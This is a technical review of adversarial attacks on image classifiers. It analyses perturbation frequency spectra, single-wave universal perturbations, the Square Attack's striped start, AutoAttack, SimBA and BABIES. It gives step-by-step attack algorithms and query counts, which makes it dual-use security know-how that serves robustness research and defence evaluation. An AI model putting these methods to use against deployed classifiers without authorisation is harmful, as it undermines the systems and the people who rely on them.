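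### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

Yin and colleagues measured Fourier sensitivity with a heat map and the perturbation spectrum with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack with full access to the model. PGD repeatedly computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image, takes a small step that raises the loss, and moves the perturbation back within the bound if it has gone outside. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image, took the Fourier transform of each successful perturbation and averaged the magnitudes at each frequency.

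The spectrum was flat for the ordinarily trained model but concentrated at low frequencies for the adversarially trained model, where it resembled the spectrum of natural images.

Yin and colleagues called the flat spectrum higher-frequency only relative to natural images. Some later papers build this comparison into their measurements. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) measures the percentage by which an attack changes the amplitude of each frequency in the image. A photograph's amplitudes fall roughly as 1/f, so a flat perturbation would typically produce percentages that rise in proportion to frequency.

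Adding up the energy in rings around the centre of the spectrum also makes a perturbation with a flat spectrum look high-frequency, because the outer rings contain more waves. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used such ring totals for perturbations of ImageNet classifiers and found that energy rose towards high frequencies. In a 224 × 224 image, a flat spectrum would have about 59 percent of its energy between 56 and 112 cycles, 15 percent between 28 and 56, and less than 0.1 percent below 3.5. A rise like this is therefore compatible with the uniform spectrum that Yin and colleagues reported.

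Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) repeated the comparison in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, using the average magnitude at each frequency, as Yin and colleagues had. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of the adversarially trained model again had less high-frequency content than those of the ordinarily trained model. On ImageNet, the ordinarily trained model's perturbations were less skewed towards high frequencies than on CIFAR-10.

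### How much the spectrum depends on the attack

Yin and colleagues warned that a perturbation's spectrum depends on how the attacker constructs it, and that this has led researchers to make many false claims about methods of detecting attacks. A detector tuned to the spectrum of one attack can miss another that spreads its energy differently across frequencies.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) is an extreme example. The attack alters the compressed code that an image generator uses to represent a picture, then decodes the result, so it can only make changes that the decoder can produce. Its perturbations were tightly concentrated around zero frequency, while those of attacks that altered pixels directly were spread much more widely.

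Attacks that work more alike produce more similar spectra. Shao and colleagues compared PGD under three ℓ∞ bounds, PGD under an ℓ2 bound and the single-step fast gradient sign method, and found highly consistent spectra. All these attacks follow the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign step used under ℓ∞ bounds discards the size of each gradient value but keeps much of the gradient's direction. If the gradient values roughly follow a bell curve, the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and its signs is 2/π, so about 64 percent of the step's energy lies along the gradient.

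In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) prove that the Fourier transform of the loss's pixel gradient is also its gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. The gradient's spectrum therefore shows how strongly the loss responds to a tiny change in each coefficient. Across many models, they found that the spectra of PGD perturbations closely matched the gradient's spectrum. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly concludes that attacks with access to a model adapt to the frequencies where it is sensitive.

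For attacks of this kind, the perturbation spectrum is largely another measurement of the model's sensitivity, made with much smaller changes than a heat map uses. Krishnamachari and colleagues also added single waves to CIFAR-10 images. Their ordinarily trained model made the most errors at medium and high frequencies, which agreed with its gradient spectrum. Their gradient spectra are totals over rings of frequencies, which tilts them towards high frequencies, but the single-wave test doesn't have this bias.

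An attacker who can only query a model does not know its gradient, so the perturbations the attacker finds partly reflect the patterns they chose to try. If they sample only low-frequency noise, the successful perturbations will be mostly low-frequency regardless of which frequencies the model is sensitive to. The spectrum of those perturbations is therefore not evidence that low frequencies were the right choice.

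### One wave for many images

While Yin and colleagues were building their heat maps, Tsuzuku and Sato were studying universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that change a model's predictions on many images. Earlier methods built such patterns step by step from training images, using the target model or a substitute. Tsuzuku and Sato instead looked for a universal pattern among single waves.

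The proof that a single wave can be the most sensitive direction of stacked convolutional layers also covers the normalisation layers common in modern networks, which act as fixed scalings once training ends. It also covers a convolutional layer with a skip connection, which adds the input back to the output. Downsampling turns the most sensitive direction into a mixture of waves because it makes some waves indistinguishable. For example, if a layer keeps every second pixel of a 224-pixel row, waves whose frequencies differ by 112 cycles have identical values at the remaining pixels.

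Tsuzuku and Sato then tested single waves on real networks. Their single Fourier attack adds the same wave to all three colour channels and clips the pixel values to the valid range. To find a good frequency, the attacker tries different waves on a batch of images and counts how often the predicted label changes. The attacker needs to see only the labels and has just two unknowns to search over, the frequency along each axis. Neighbouring frequencies tend to have similar effects because a small filter, typically 3 × 3 pixels, responds to them almost identically, so the attacker doesn't have to test every frequency.

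Most of the convolutional networks had clear clusters of sensitive frequencies. Two controls suggest that the convolutional structure matters. A network with two fully connected layers of 1,000 units and no convolutions had no such clusters on most datasets. Changing a single pixel by up to the full brightness range also had almost no effect on the convolutional networks, although on CIFAR-10 such a change can have about the same ℓ2 norm as a wave that peaks at 10/255.

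Four ImageNet networks were most sensitive to waves at middle frequencies and relatively robust to those at the highest frequencies. These maps place the highest frequencies in the centre, the reverse of Yin and colleagues' arrangement, so a quick comparison of the figures can be misleading.

Tsuzuku and Sato then averaged the four networks' heat maps and chose the one wave whose frequency changed the most predictions. They also tried a signed version, which sets each value of the wave to the positive or negative limit by its sign, turning the smooth wave into hard-edged stripes. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images whose predicted class changed. The optimised universal perturbations are the best for each network from an earlier published set.

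| Perturbation | ℓ∞ bound | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Single wave | 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Signed wave | 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Optimised universal perturbation | 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Random noise | 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Single wave | 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
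| Signed wave | 20/255 | 74.1 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 62.5 |

At the smaller bound, a single wave changed about four times as many predictions as random noise. The wave has a somewhat larger ℓ2 norm, because uniform noise is seldom close to the limits, but this can't explain the difference. Random noise at the 20/255 bound has a typical value of about 11.5/255, so its ℓ2 norm is larger than that of any perturbation within 10/255, yet it changed fewer than 20 percent of predictions.

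Guo and colleagues' random-noise test included no patterns like the signed wave, which uses the full ℓ∞ bound at every pixel. The signed wave has about 1.4 times the ℓ2 norm of the smooth wave. It contains the smooth wave at about 1.27 times the strength, plus weaker waves at higher frequencies that create the hard edges. At 10/255 it did better than the smooth wave on all four networks, although the gain was large only for GoogLeNet. At 20/255 it did slightly worse on ResNet-50 and DenseNet.

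The effect of a wave also varied between networks on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, with a separate wave for each network and a bound of 10/255, it changed 82 percent of predictions for a Wide ResNet, 72 percent for a VGG network, 63 percent for LeNet and 51 percent for DenseNet. Random noise changed 5 to 8 percent. Tsuzuku and Sato suggested that LeNet and DenseNet were less affected because of max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Max-pooling mixes waves together, and their proof does not cover it. On handwritten digits, three of the four networks were almost unaffected even with a bound of 30/255.

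Some universal perturbations made by other methods are also waves. *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata* (2020) describes patterns grown from simple local rules. In most cases, keeping only their strongest frequencies had little effect on their appearance or success rates. The exception was a group of patterns made to attack the InceptionV3 network, so not every effective pattern of this kind is a single wave.

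### A wave as the first guess

Yin and colleagues pointed out that a single wave could serve as a one-query attack. On ImageNet, adding certain waves with v = 24 reduced accuracy to below 10 percent, while the images remained recognisable. The smaller waves from the main heat map, with v = 15.7, could reduce it to below 30 percent. The model classified 76 percent of clean images correctly, so the most effective waves must have changed the label of at least 87 percent of those correctly classified images at v = 24 and 61 percent at v = 15.7.

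These waves had random signs, so the attacker did not need to know where to place the light and dark stripes. With two classes and a straight boundary between them, a wave and its opposite can't both cause a mistake, so a random sign would work at most half the time. With 1,000 classes, the opposite wave can push the image into a different wrong class. This helps little in a targeted attack, which needs one particular class, and neither paper tested targeted attacks with waves.

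A wave with v = 24 peaks at about 39/255, roughly three times the ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues used. For that bound, the 35 to 50 percent that Tsuzuku and Sato measured at 10/255 is a better guide to how often a first guess might succeed, though it may still be too high. They counted every changed prediction, including those on images the model already misclassified. Such images don't need an attack, and their predicted labels probably change more easily than those of correctly classified images.

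A single query is enough only if the attacker already knows which wave to use. The ImageNet heat map has nearly 2,000 distinct waves, and testing each on the 50,000 validation images takes about 100 million classifications. An attacker could run this search on their own model, without querying the target, and then use the resulting wave on the target. The success of one wave on four ImageNet networks makes this plausible, but Tsuzuku and Sato chose the wave using those same four networks. To measure transfer properly, they would have had to choose the wave using three of the networks and test it on the fourth.

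The choice of wave also depends on how the target model was trained. Adversarial training and noise training made the CIFAR-10 models much more robust to higher-frequency waves, so a wave chosen on an ordinary model could work poorly against models trained in these ways. Lower-frequency waves would be the natural alternative, but the heat maps do not show how well they would work under a tight bound.

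The heat maps are a better guide to choosing a starting perturbation than the PGD spectra. A starting perturbation has to work before the attacker knows how the model responds to the particular image, so its success depends on weaknesses that many images share. PGD uses the gradient to tailor each perturbation to one image, and averaging the magnitudes discards the positions of the waves. Single waves did far better than white noise on models similar to the ordinary ones, even though the flat average PGD spectrum for ordinary models might suggest that white noise would work equally well.

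A wave that succeeds on 40 percent of images would probably save less than 40 percent of an attack's queries, because those images are likely to be the ones closest to a decision boundary, where a search would have succeeded quickly anyway. For the remaining images, the attack has to continue from the wave or start again with something else. Neither paper ran a search after a wave failed, so their results don't show whether a failed wave is a better or worse starting point than random noise.

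## 2019–2020: the vertical stripes of the Square Attack

In November 2019, Andriushchenko and colleagues released the Square Attack, a score-based attack that does not estimate gradients. Its first query adds vertical stripes to the image, and if that fails, it continues with random search. With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, it took an average of 197 queries on InceptionV3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. It failed on 0.3 percent of images for InceptionV3 and on none for the other two networks.

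### The algorithm

The untargeted attack tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means that the model misclassifies the image. For an image of w × w pixels with three colour channels, the ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. For each column of pixels and each channel, pick +ε or −ε at random and add it to every pixel in that column. Clip the result to the valid brightness range and query the model. Stop if the margin is negative.
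2. Set the side h of the next square to the whole number nearest √(p·w²), where p is the fraction of the image that the square should cover.
3. Place the square at random, anywhere it fits inside the image. For each channel, pick +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
4. Clip the perturbation to the range from −ε to +ε, and the image to the valid brightness range.
5. Query the model. Keep the change if it lowered the margin, and undo it otherwise.
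6. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is negative or the query budget runs out.

The attack adds 2ε instead of ε so that each square overwrites the perturbation already there. If the square adds +2ε in a channel, a value at −ε moves to +ε, and a value already at +ε is clipped back to +ε. The whole square therefore has the same value in that channel. With two possible values in each of three channels, a square can have eight colours.

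Except at pixels too close to black or white, every value of the perturbation is always +ε or −ε, so the perturbation is about as long as the ℓ∞ bound permits.

The squares shrink as the attack goes on. On ImageNet, p starts at 0.05, and the attack halves it at fixed points. For a budget of 10,000 queries, the text of the paper lists eight halvings. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, gives the original schedule as nine, with an extra one at 500. The code of torchattacks, an open-source Python library of attacks, has the same nine. For other budgets, the attack rescales the schedule in proportion.

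The table applies the nine-point schedule to a 224-pixel image. The last column gives the calculated share of a single square's energy that lies in the low-frequency subspace of ratio r = 1/8, roughly averaged over positions.

| From iteration | p | Side of square (pixels) | Energy in the r = 1/8 subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 50 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 35 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.0125 | 25 | 87% |
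| 200 | 0.00625 | 18 | 82% |
| 500 | 0.0031 | 13 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 9 | 66% |
| 2,000 | 0.0008 | 6 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | 4 | 21% |
| 6,000 | 0.0002 | 3 | 13% |
| 8,000 | 0.0001 | 2 | 6% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because a convolutional filter responds most fully to a patch that covers its whole window. For a given number of pixels, a square contains the most such windows. A 3 × 3 filter fits inside a 50 × 50 square at 48² = 2,304 positions. The same 2,500 pixels scattered across the image would rarely fill a window.

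### The reason given for the stripes

Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that convolutional networks were particularly sensitive to the stripes, and cited Yin and colleagues' work on "high frequency perturbations" for further discussion. They did not justify the stripes as a low-frequency pattern.

Yin and colleagues called frequencies "high" relative to those in photographs, and their heat maps only partly support the choice of stripes. About 28 percent of the stripes' energy lies within the range of the main ImageNet map, and all of that portion falls on a single line through the centre. Yin and colleagues did not single out vertical stripes as especially harmful. They also tested one wave at a time, whereas the Square Attack's stripes are a random mixture of many waves.

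### The spectrum of the stripes

The attack's one-pixel stripes form broad bands as well as fine lines, because it picks each column's sign at random. Strictly alternating black and white stripes would make the finest possible pattern, but with random signs, neighbouring columns match half the time. In a 224-pixel image, the longest run of equal columns in a channel is typically about eight pixels wide.

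Let s_n be the random sign of column n in one channel. The perturbation is δ(m, n) = ε·s_n in every row m, ignoring the limits of the brightness range. Its Fourier transform splits into two sums:

$$S(u,v)=\varepsilon\left(\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}e^{-2\pi i um/N}\right)\left(\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}s_n\,e^{-2\pi i vn/N}\right).$$

The first sum equals N when u = 0 and vanishes for every other u. All the energy therefore lies at zero vertical frequency, as one would expect from a pattern that never changes from top to bottom. In the second sum the signs are independent, so the products of different columns' signs average to zero and the expected squared size is N for every v. Together these give

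$$\mathbb{E}\,|S(0,v)|^2=\varepsilon^2N^3 .$$

The vertical stripes spread their energy evenly, in expectation, over all horizontal frequencies. White noise with values of ±ε has an expected energy of ε²N² at each of the N² entries of the spectrum. The stripes have the same total energy, but all of it falls on the N entries of one line, so each of these has N times as much expected energy as under white noise. For a 224×224 image, that is 224 times as much.

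In the DCT of the stripes, only the N coefficients with j = 0 can be nonzero, and each has the same expected energy. The subspace of ratio r keeps a fraction r of these coefficients, so it contains a fraction r of the stripes' energy. It contains only r² of the energy of white noise, because the restriction applies along both axes.

| Low-frequency subspace | Vertical stripes | White noise |
|---|---|---|
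| r = 1/8 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| r = 1/4 | 25% | 6.3% |
| r = 1/2 | 50% | 25% |

At r = 1/8, the stripes have eight times as much low-frequency energy as white noise, but seven-eighths of their energy is outside the low-frequency subspace.

The stripes also differ from Tsuzuku and Sato's signed wave, which typically has about 81 percent of its energy at one frequency. In a random set of stripes, the strongest wave in a channel has only about 5 percent of the energy. An attacker using random stripes doesn't have to know which wave the target is most sensitive to, but most of the perturbation's energy goes into waves that may have little effect.

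Concentrating the energy on one line of the Fourier spectrum helps only if the model is sensitive to the frequencies on that line. The effect of white noise on a roughly linear classifier depends on the classifier's average sensitivity to all 150,528 waves of an ImageNet input, while the effect of vertical stripes depends on 672 of them, 224 in each channel.

A 3 × 3 filter whose rows each have the weights −1, 0 and 1 detects vertical edges. In a pattern of vertical stripes, all rows are identical, so the contributions from each column of the filter reinforce each other. The filter's mean squared response to the stripes is 18ε², compared with 6ε² for white noise. The same filter turned by 90 degrees detects horizontal edges and doesn't respond to vertical stripes at all, because the weights in each column add up to zero. Whether stripes beat white noise on a real network therefore depends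 on the filters it has learned and on how later layers combine them.

### From stripes to patches

Each square the attack accepts replaces the stripes beneath it with a patch of constant colour. At first, each patch is 50 pixels wide and covers 5 percent of the image. About 93 percent of such a patch's energy is in the r = 1/8 subspace, compared with 12.5 percent for the stripes it replaces. The first accepted square therefore raises the low-frequency share of the whole perturbation by about four percentage points.

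The low frequencies in the Square Attack thus come mainly from the search. Its restriction to squares is looser than the one Guo and colleagues imposed, because a square has sharp edges and its size changes over time. In the last 4,000 of 10,000 iterations, the squares are only two or three pixels wide and no more low-frequency than the original stripes.

Most attacks on ordinary networks end long before that. The median on ResNet-50 was 11 queries, the striped start plus ten squares. Even if the attack accepted all ten squares and none of them overlapped, they would cover only half of the image. So for at least half of the images, stripes still make up at least 50 percent of the perturbation when the attack succeeds.

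### Replacing the start on ResNet-50

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested different starts on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The square updates were the same in all four runs.

| Starting perturbation | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Uniform random noise | 91 | 26 |

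Compared with random noise, vertical stripes lowered the average number of queries by 20 percent and the median by 58 percent. This is a large gain for an attacker limited to about a dozen queries per image, since the striped start reaches 50 percent success at 11 queries and the random one only at 26. It matters much less to an attacker who can make thousands of queries.

These differences are larger than the variation between runs. When Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the attack with different random seeds, the average was 72 ± 2 queries and the median was 11 ± 1.

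The gap between vertical and horizontal stripes is therefore unlikely to be chance. Frequency alone can't explain it either, because turning one pattern by 90 degrees gives the other, and both have the same share of energy in every low-frequency subspace. The attack needed 10 more queries on average with horizontal stripes than with vertical ones, and 7 more at the median. Horizontal stripes saved 8 queries over random noise on both measures, so the direction of the stripes mattered about as much as using stripes instead of noise.

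The cause might be that the photographs have a top and a bottom, so a network trained on them need not respond equally to vertical and horizontal patterns. Some of the advantage might also be specific to the networks used to develop the attack. A comparison across many networks could separate these explanations, but this one covers a single ResNet-50.

The result for random squares counts against the idea that a start should be as low-frequency as possible. Squares more than three pixels wide had a larger share of their energy in the r = 1/8 subspace than the stripes did. Like the stripes, the squares also set every value to the limit, so they didn't lose length under the ℓ∞ bound as smooth noise does. Still, random squares did worse than stripes in either direction and, on average, hardly better than noise.

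One possible reason is that every update already adds a square, so starting from random squares resembles accepting a few updates without checking them. Stripes add fine horizontal detail that large squares cannot produce. If this is right, the best start depends on the search that follows it, and stripes might be a poor choice for an attack that already searches fine patterns.

### Start and search compared

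Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran both starts with unstructured updates, which change scattered pixels instead of a square. Together with the previous results, these runs give a two-by-two comparison of start and update type. Each cell contains the average number of queries, then the median.

| Updates | Uniform random start | Vertical stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 393 / 132 | 401 / 48 |
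| Squares | 91 / 26 | 73 / 11 |

Switching from unstructured updates to squares reduced the average by a factor of 4.3 with the random start and 5.5 with the stripes. No change of start reduced it nearly as much, so the Square Attack's efficiency on this network comes mostly from its search distribution.

With unstructured updates, the stripes lowered the median from 132 to 48 but left the average almost unchanged. A few difficult images can greatly raise the average without affecting the median. If the easier half of the attacks became faster and the average stayed the same, the harder half must have become slower.

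This pattern would arise if the starting perturbation changed the margin by a random amount that averages zero. A perturbation to which the classifier is more sensitive would then produce larger changes in both directions. More images would be misclassified immediately or nearly so, but more would also begin the search further from a mistake than they would with noise that affects the classifier less. The median query count would fall, while the average could rise or fall. An attacker could reduce the harm from bad starts by using a second query to test the opposite stripes and continuing from the better of the two, but the Square Attack doesn't do this.

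With square updates, the average did fall from 91 to 73, so the model is incomplete. Large squares may repair a bad start faster than scattered pixels, because a single accepted square removes all the stripes in 5 percent of the image.

### A median of one query on VGG

On VGG-16, the median was one query. Since the attack succeeded on every image, the stripes alone must have caused a mistake on at least half of them, before the search began. The other images raised the average to 31 queries. If exactly half the images needed one query, the others needed 61 on average.

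Random noise would probably not have done this, since it changed only about a fifth of VGG16's predictions at a similar strength in Tsuzuku and Sato's tests. Their signed wave changed about half, at a somewhat tighter bound than the Square Attack's. The two studies used different images and slightly different versions of the network, so we can't tell from them whether random stripes work better or worse than a carefully chosen wave. The results suggest that VGG networks are unusually easy to fool with wave-like patterns, since the signed wave was less effective on the other three networks.

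The stripes' high success rate on VGG doesn't carry over to two other convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. The attack's median query counts on these networks were 11 and 24, so the stripes alone succeeded on fewer than half of the images for each.

### A different start under the ℓ2 bound

Under an ℓ2 bound, the Square Attack divides the image into a 5 × 5 grid and puts a small pattern in each cell instead of using stripes. On a 224-pixel image, each cell is 44 pixels wide. According to the code in torchattacks, one half of each cell is positive and the other half negative, with values that are largest at the centre of each half and decrease towards its edges. The attack divides the cell horizontally or vertically at random, picks random signs for the channels, and scales the whole perturbation to length ε.

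This start has far less fine detail than the stripes. Each cell's positive and negative halves form roughly one cycle, so much of the pattern varies at around five cycles per image, well inside the r = 1/8 subspace.

The search also differs, because an ℓ2 bound limits the total energy and any energy added in one place has to be taken from another. Each update picks two square windows at random, clears the perturbation in one, and uses that energy, plus any unused energy, to strengthen the pattern in the other. As the attack proceeds, the perturbation gathers in the parts of the image where it has the most effect.

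Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared several starts under the ℓ2 bound, and the choice had only a small effect. One likely reason is that their ImageNet bound, ε = 5, is about a quarter of the length of the stripes in the ℓ∞ attack. Spread over the whole image, a perturbation of length 5 changes a typical pixel value by only 0.013. Few images are so close to a decision boundary that such a weak pattern would cause a mistake without any search. An ℓ2 attacker also gains by concentrating the perturbation in a few places, which it cannot choose well before querying the model. The finding that a striped start helps therefore applies to ℓ∞ attacks with a fairly loose bound.

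### AutoAttack and current libraries

The Square Attack became a standard test of defences as part of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined it with two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and with FAB, a gradient-based attack that searches for the smallest perturbation. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack runs the Square Attack once, with 5,000 queries.

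AutoAttack includes the Square Attack because some defences make gradients useless without making the model robust. On one such CIFAR-10 model, FAB had no success and the better PGD version left 32 percent of images correctly classified, while the Square Attack left 20 percent. Of the 28 CIFAR-10 models in the main ℓ∞ comparison, this was the only one on which the Square Attack was the strongest single attack. On handwritten digits, it was the strongest or tied for strongest on all nine models. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model with a bound of 4/255, the Square Attack reduced accuracy from 63 to 47 percent, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 28 percent.

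AutoAttack changed the sizes of the squares but kept the stripes. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, report that it starts with p = 0.8 instead of 0.3, the original CIFAR-10 default. It also shrinks the squares on a 10,000-query schedule, although its default budget is 5,000 queries. The torchattacks version, which refers to AutoAttack's code, draws one random sign for each column and channel and repeats it down the column. It has the same defaults for p and the budget, but it rescales the schedule to the budget, so its squares begin to shrink after about five iterations instead of ten.

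With p = 0.8, the first square on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image is 29 pixels wide and covers 82 percent of the image. If the attack accepts that square, stripes remain only in a narrow border, and the perturbation is close to a uniform tint. In the original ImageNet setting, an accepted square removes 5 percent of the stripes.

AutoAttack results are poor evidence for or against a striped start, because a good first guess mainly affects how quickly an attack succeeds, and the benchmark records only which images the model still classifies correctly after all the queries. Many of the models it tests are also adversarially trained. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 maps, adversarial training protected models against the higher-frequency waves that contain most of the stripes' energy.

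The benchmark is still widely used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it popular and applies it to 1,024 validation images under a range of ℓ∞ bounds.

### Later work on convolutional networks

Later studies of the Square Attack on convolutional networks mostly changed the search and kept the striped start. Yatsura and colleagues trained two small neural networks to control the updates. One sets the size of the next square from the number of queries so far and the recent rate of accepted changes, and the other chooses the square's colour. They trained these controllers using the gradients of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, then applied them to other models using only queries. Compared with the hand-designed schedules, the learned updates lowered accuracy under attack by up to 5.6 percent on CIFAR-10 models and by up to 20 percent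 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. Both versions started from the same stripes, so these gains came entirely from the search distribution.

Wang repeated the original attack on the same three ImageNet architectures and obtained similar averages: 217 queries for InceptionV3, 78 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16. Drawing several squares in each iteration made the attack slower, with 16 squares raising the ResNet-50 average to 194. Changing the halving points had a smaller effect. One schedule that shrank the squares sooner raised the average from 78 to 92, and another lowered it to 74. The 14-query increase is nearly as large as the 18-query increase Andriushchenko and colleagues found when they replaced the stripes with random noise, so on this network the start matters about as much as a moderately good choice of schedule.

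*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) provides indirect evidence about how the start and the search interact. The study laid 50 squares over a fixed pattern of vertical stripes, then used several methods to adjust the squares' positions and sizes. Two of these methods, NES and consensus hopping, move towards better points by averaging random samples. On VGG-16, both had a median of one query among successful attacks. NES failed on 15 percent of images, so its first query must have succeeded on at least 43 percent of all images. That query contained squares as well as stripes, so the stripes may be only partly responsible for these successes.

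The same two methods had medians of more than 3,000 queries on ResNet-50 and nearly 4,000 on InceptionV3. When the first query failed, the striped start helped them little, because moving a fixed set of squares was a poor way to continue the search. Roith and colleagues did much better with a third method, consensus-based optimization, once they let it add new random squares as the original attack does. It then averaged 96 queries on ResNet-50 and 40 on VGG-16.

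Roith and colleagues adopted the stripes because the original work had reported a significant improvement. They did not run their attacks without the stripes, and neither did Wang or Yatsura and colleagues. For convolutional networks, the evidence favoring vertical stripes over other starts still comes mainly from the original comparison on one ResNet-50.

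## 2018–2025: where other query attacks use low frequencies

Most other query attacks that rely on low frequencies use them in the search rather than in the starting perturbation. Some add one smooth wave at a time, and others average the effects of many smooth random patterns to estimate a gradient. A few describe the whole perturbation with a handful of parameters, so even their first guess is a structured pattern.

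Researchers usually compared these attacks with unstructured versions, so any improvement could come from the low frequencies or from having fewer dimensions to search, as with the attacks of Guo, Frank and Weinberger. It could also come from spatial smoothness, if any smooth pattern works just as well.

### Adding one wave at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, a score-based attack that takes fewer than 20 lines of code. It draws on a fixed set of directions, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other:

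1. Pick a direction q at random that the attack has not used yet.
2. Add εq to the image and query the model. Keep the change if the probability of the correct class falls.
3. Otherwise, subtract εq instead and query again. Keep that change if the probability falls.
4. Repeat until the model makes a mistake.

Because the directions are perpendicular, the perturbation has length ε√T after T accepted changes of step size ε. The experiments used ε = 0.2.

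Each direction in plain SimBA changes one colour value of one pixel, while each direction in SimBA-DCT is a cosine wave. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried all the available ones. The table compares the two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Median queries | Average queries | Success rate |
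|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, untargeted | 944 | 1,665 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT, untargeted | 582 | 1,283 | 97.8% |
| SimBA, targeted | 7,038 | 7,899 | 100% |
| SimBA-DCT, targeted | 4,854 | 8,824 | 96.5% |

The waves lowered the median number of queries by 38 percent in untargeted attacks and 31 percent in targeted ones. In targeted attacks, they also raised the average and the failure rate. Low frequencies made the search faster for most images, but for a few they made it much slower or left no perturbation to find.

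If a classifier is roughly linear, low-frequency waves must outperform single pixels because of their frequency, not simply because they are waves. Each step changes the score in proportion to the gradient's coefficient along the step's direction. The average squared coefficient is the same over all 150,528 waves as over all 150,528 pixel values, because both sets describe the same gradient. So if the lowest-frequency waves do better than pixels, their coefficients must be larger on average than those of the remaining waves.

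Real networks are not that linear, though. Guo, Gardner and colleagues found that 98 percent of low-frequency waves lowered the correct class's probability when either added or subtracted, compared with 73 percent of single-pixel changes. With linear class scores, both figures would be 100 percent. Part of the advantage may therefore come from spreading a change over the whole image. High-frequency waves would also do this, but the researchers did not test them.

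On CIFAR-10, the waves brought no benefit, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues attributed to the smaller images. Targeted attacks took a median of 312 queries with waves and 297 with pixels.

SimBA-DCT provides little evidence about starting perturbations, because its first query adds only a single wave with an L2 norm of 0.2, which changes no pixel value by more than half a brightness step.

### The parabola claim

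In *Exploiting the local parabolic landscapes of adversarial losses*, Tran, Lu and Zhang studied why adding waves changes a model's loss more predictably than changing single pixels. They argue that the loss follows a nearly parabolic curve as the strength of an added wave varies, while the curve for a single pixel has sharp bends.

Their argument uses a one-dimensional signal of N values. A filter with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ slides along it, a ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, and max-pooling keeps the larger of two neighbouring outputs. The loss bends sharply when the ReLU switches on or off, or when max-pooling switches from one output to the other. For a single pixel, the slope of the pooled output can jump by up to |w₁| + |w₂|. For a low-frequency cosine wave with index n, they bound the jump by

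$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{N}}\left|\sin\frac{n\pi}{2N}\right|\left(|w_1|+|w_2|+|w_3|\right).$$

With N = 224 and n = 28, this is about 4 percent of the sum of the absolute weights. Neighbouring values of a slow wave are almost equal, so it makes little difference which of the two outputs max-pooling keeps.

The bound leaves out the jumps in slope that occur when a ReLU switches on or off. Each jump is as large as the filter's full response to the wave, and it need not shrink as the frequency falls. The jumps are still small for waves of any frequency, because a wave spreads its length over all N values. The argument therefore supports choosing waves over pixels more strongly than it supports choosing low frequencies over high ones.

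The experiments also compared waves with pixels only. Tran and colleagues fitted parabolas to the loss along 100 random directions for each of 50 images, on four classifiers. The parabolas fit much better for waves than for pixels, and better on adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones.

Their attack, BABIES, uses the parabola to save queries. It measures the loss L₊ after adding a wave of length ε and L₋ after subtracting it, and compares both with the current loss L₀. If either is lower than L₀, the attack moves there. If neither is, it fits a parabola to the three values and moves to the minimum, at a distance along the wave of

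$$t^*=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{L_- - L_+}{L_+ - 2L_0 + L_-}.$$

This move is never longer than ε/2 and needs no further query, because the attack takes the new loss from the parabola. A failed pair of queries still yields some progress. Once the perturbation reaches its ℓ2 bound, the attack moves along the sphere at that bound instead of in straight lines.

In targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet models, BABIES needed 39 percent fewer queries than the next-best attack on InceptionV3 and 13 percent fewer on ResNet-50. In untargeted attacks, it needed slightly more queries than the Square Attack and succeeded slightly more often. SimBA-DCT uses the same kind of waves, so any advantage BABIES has over it must come from the larger steps, the parabola or the movement along the sphere, not from frequency.

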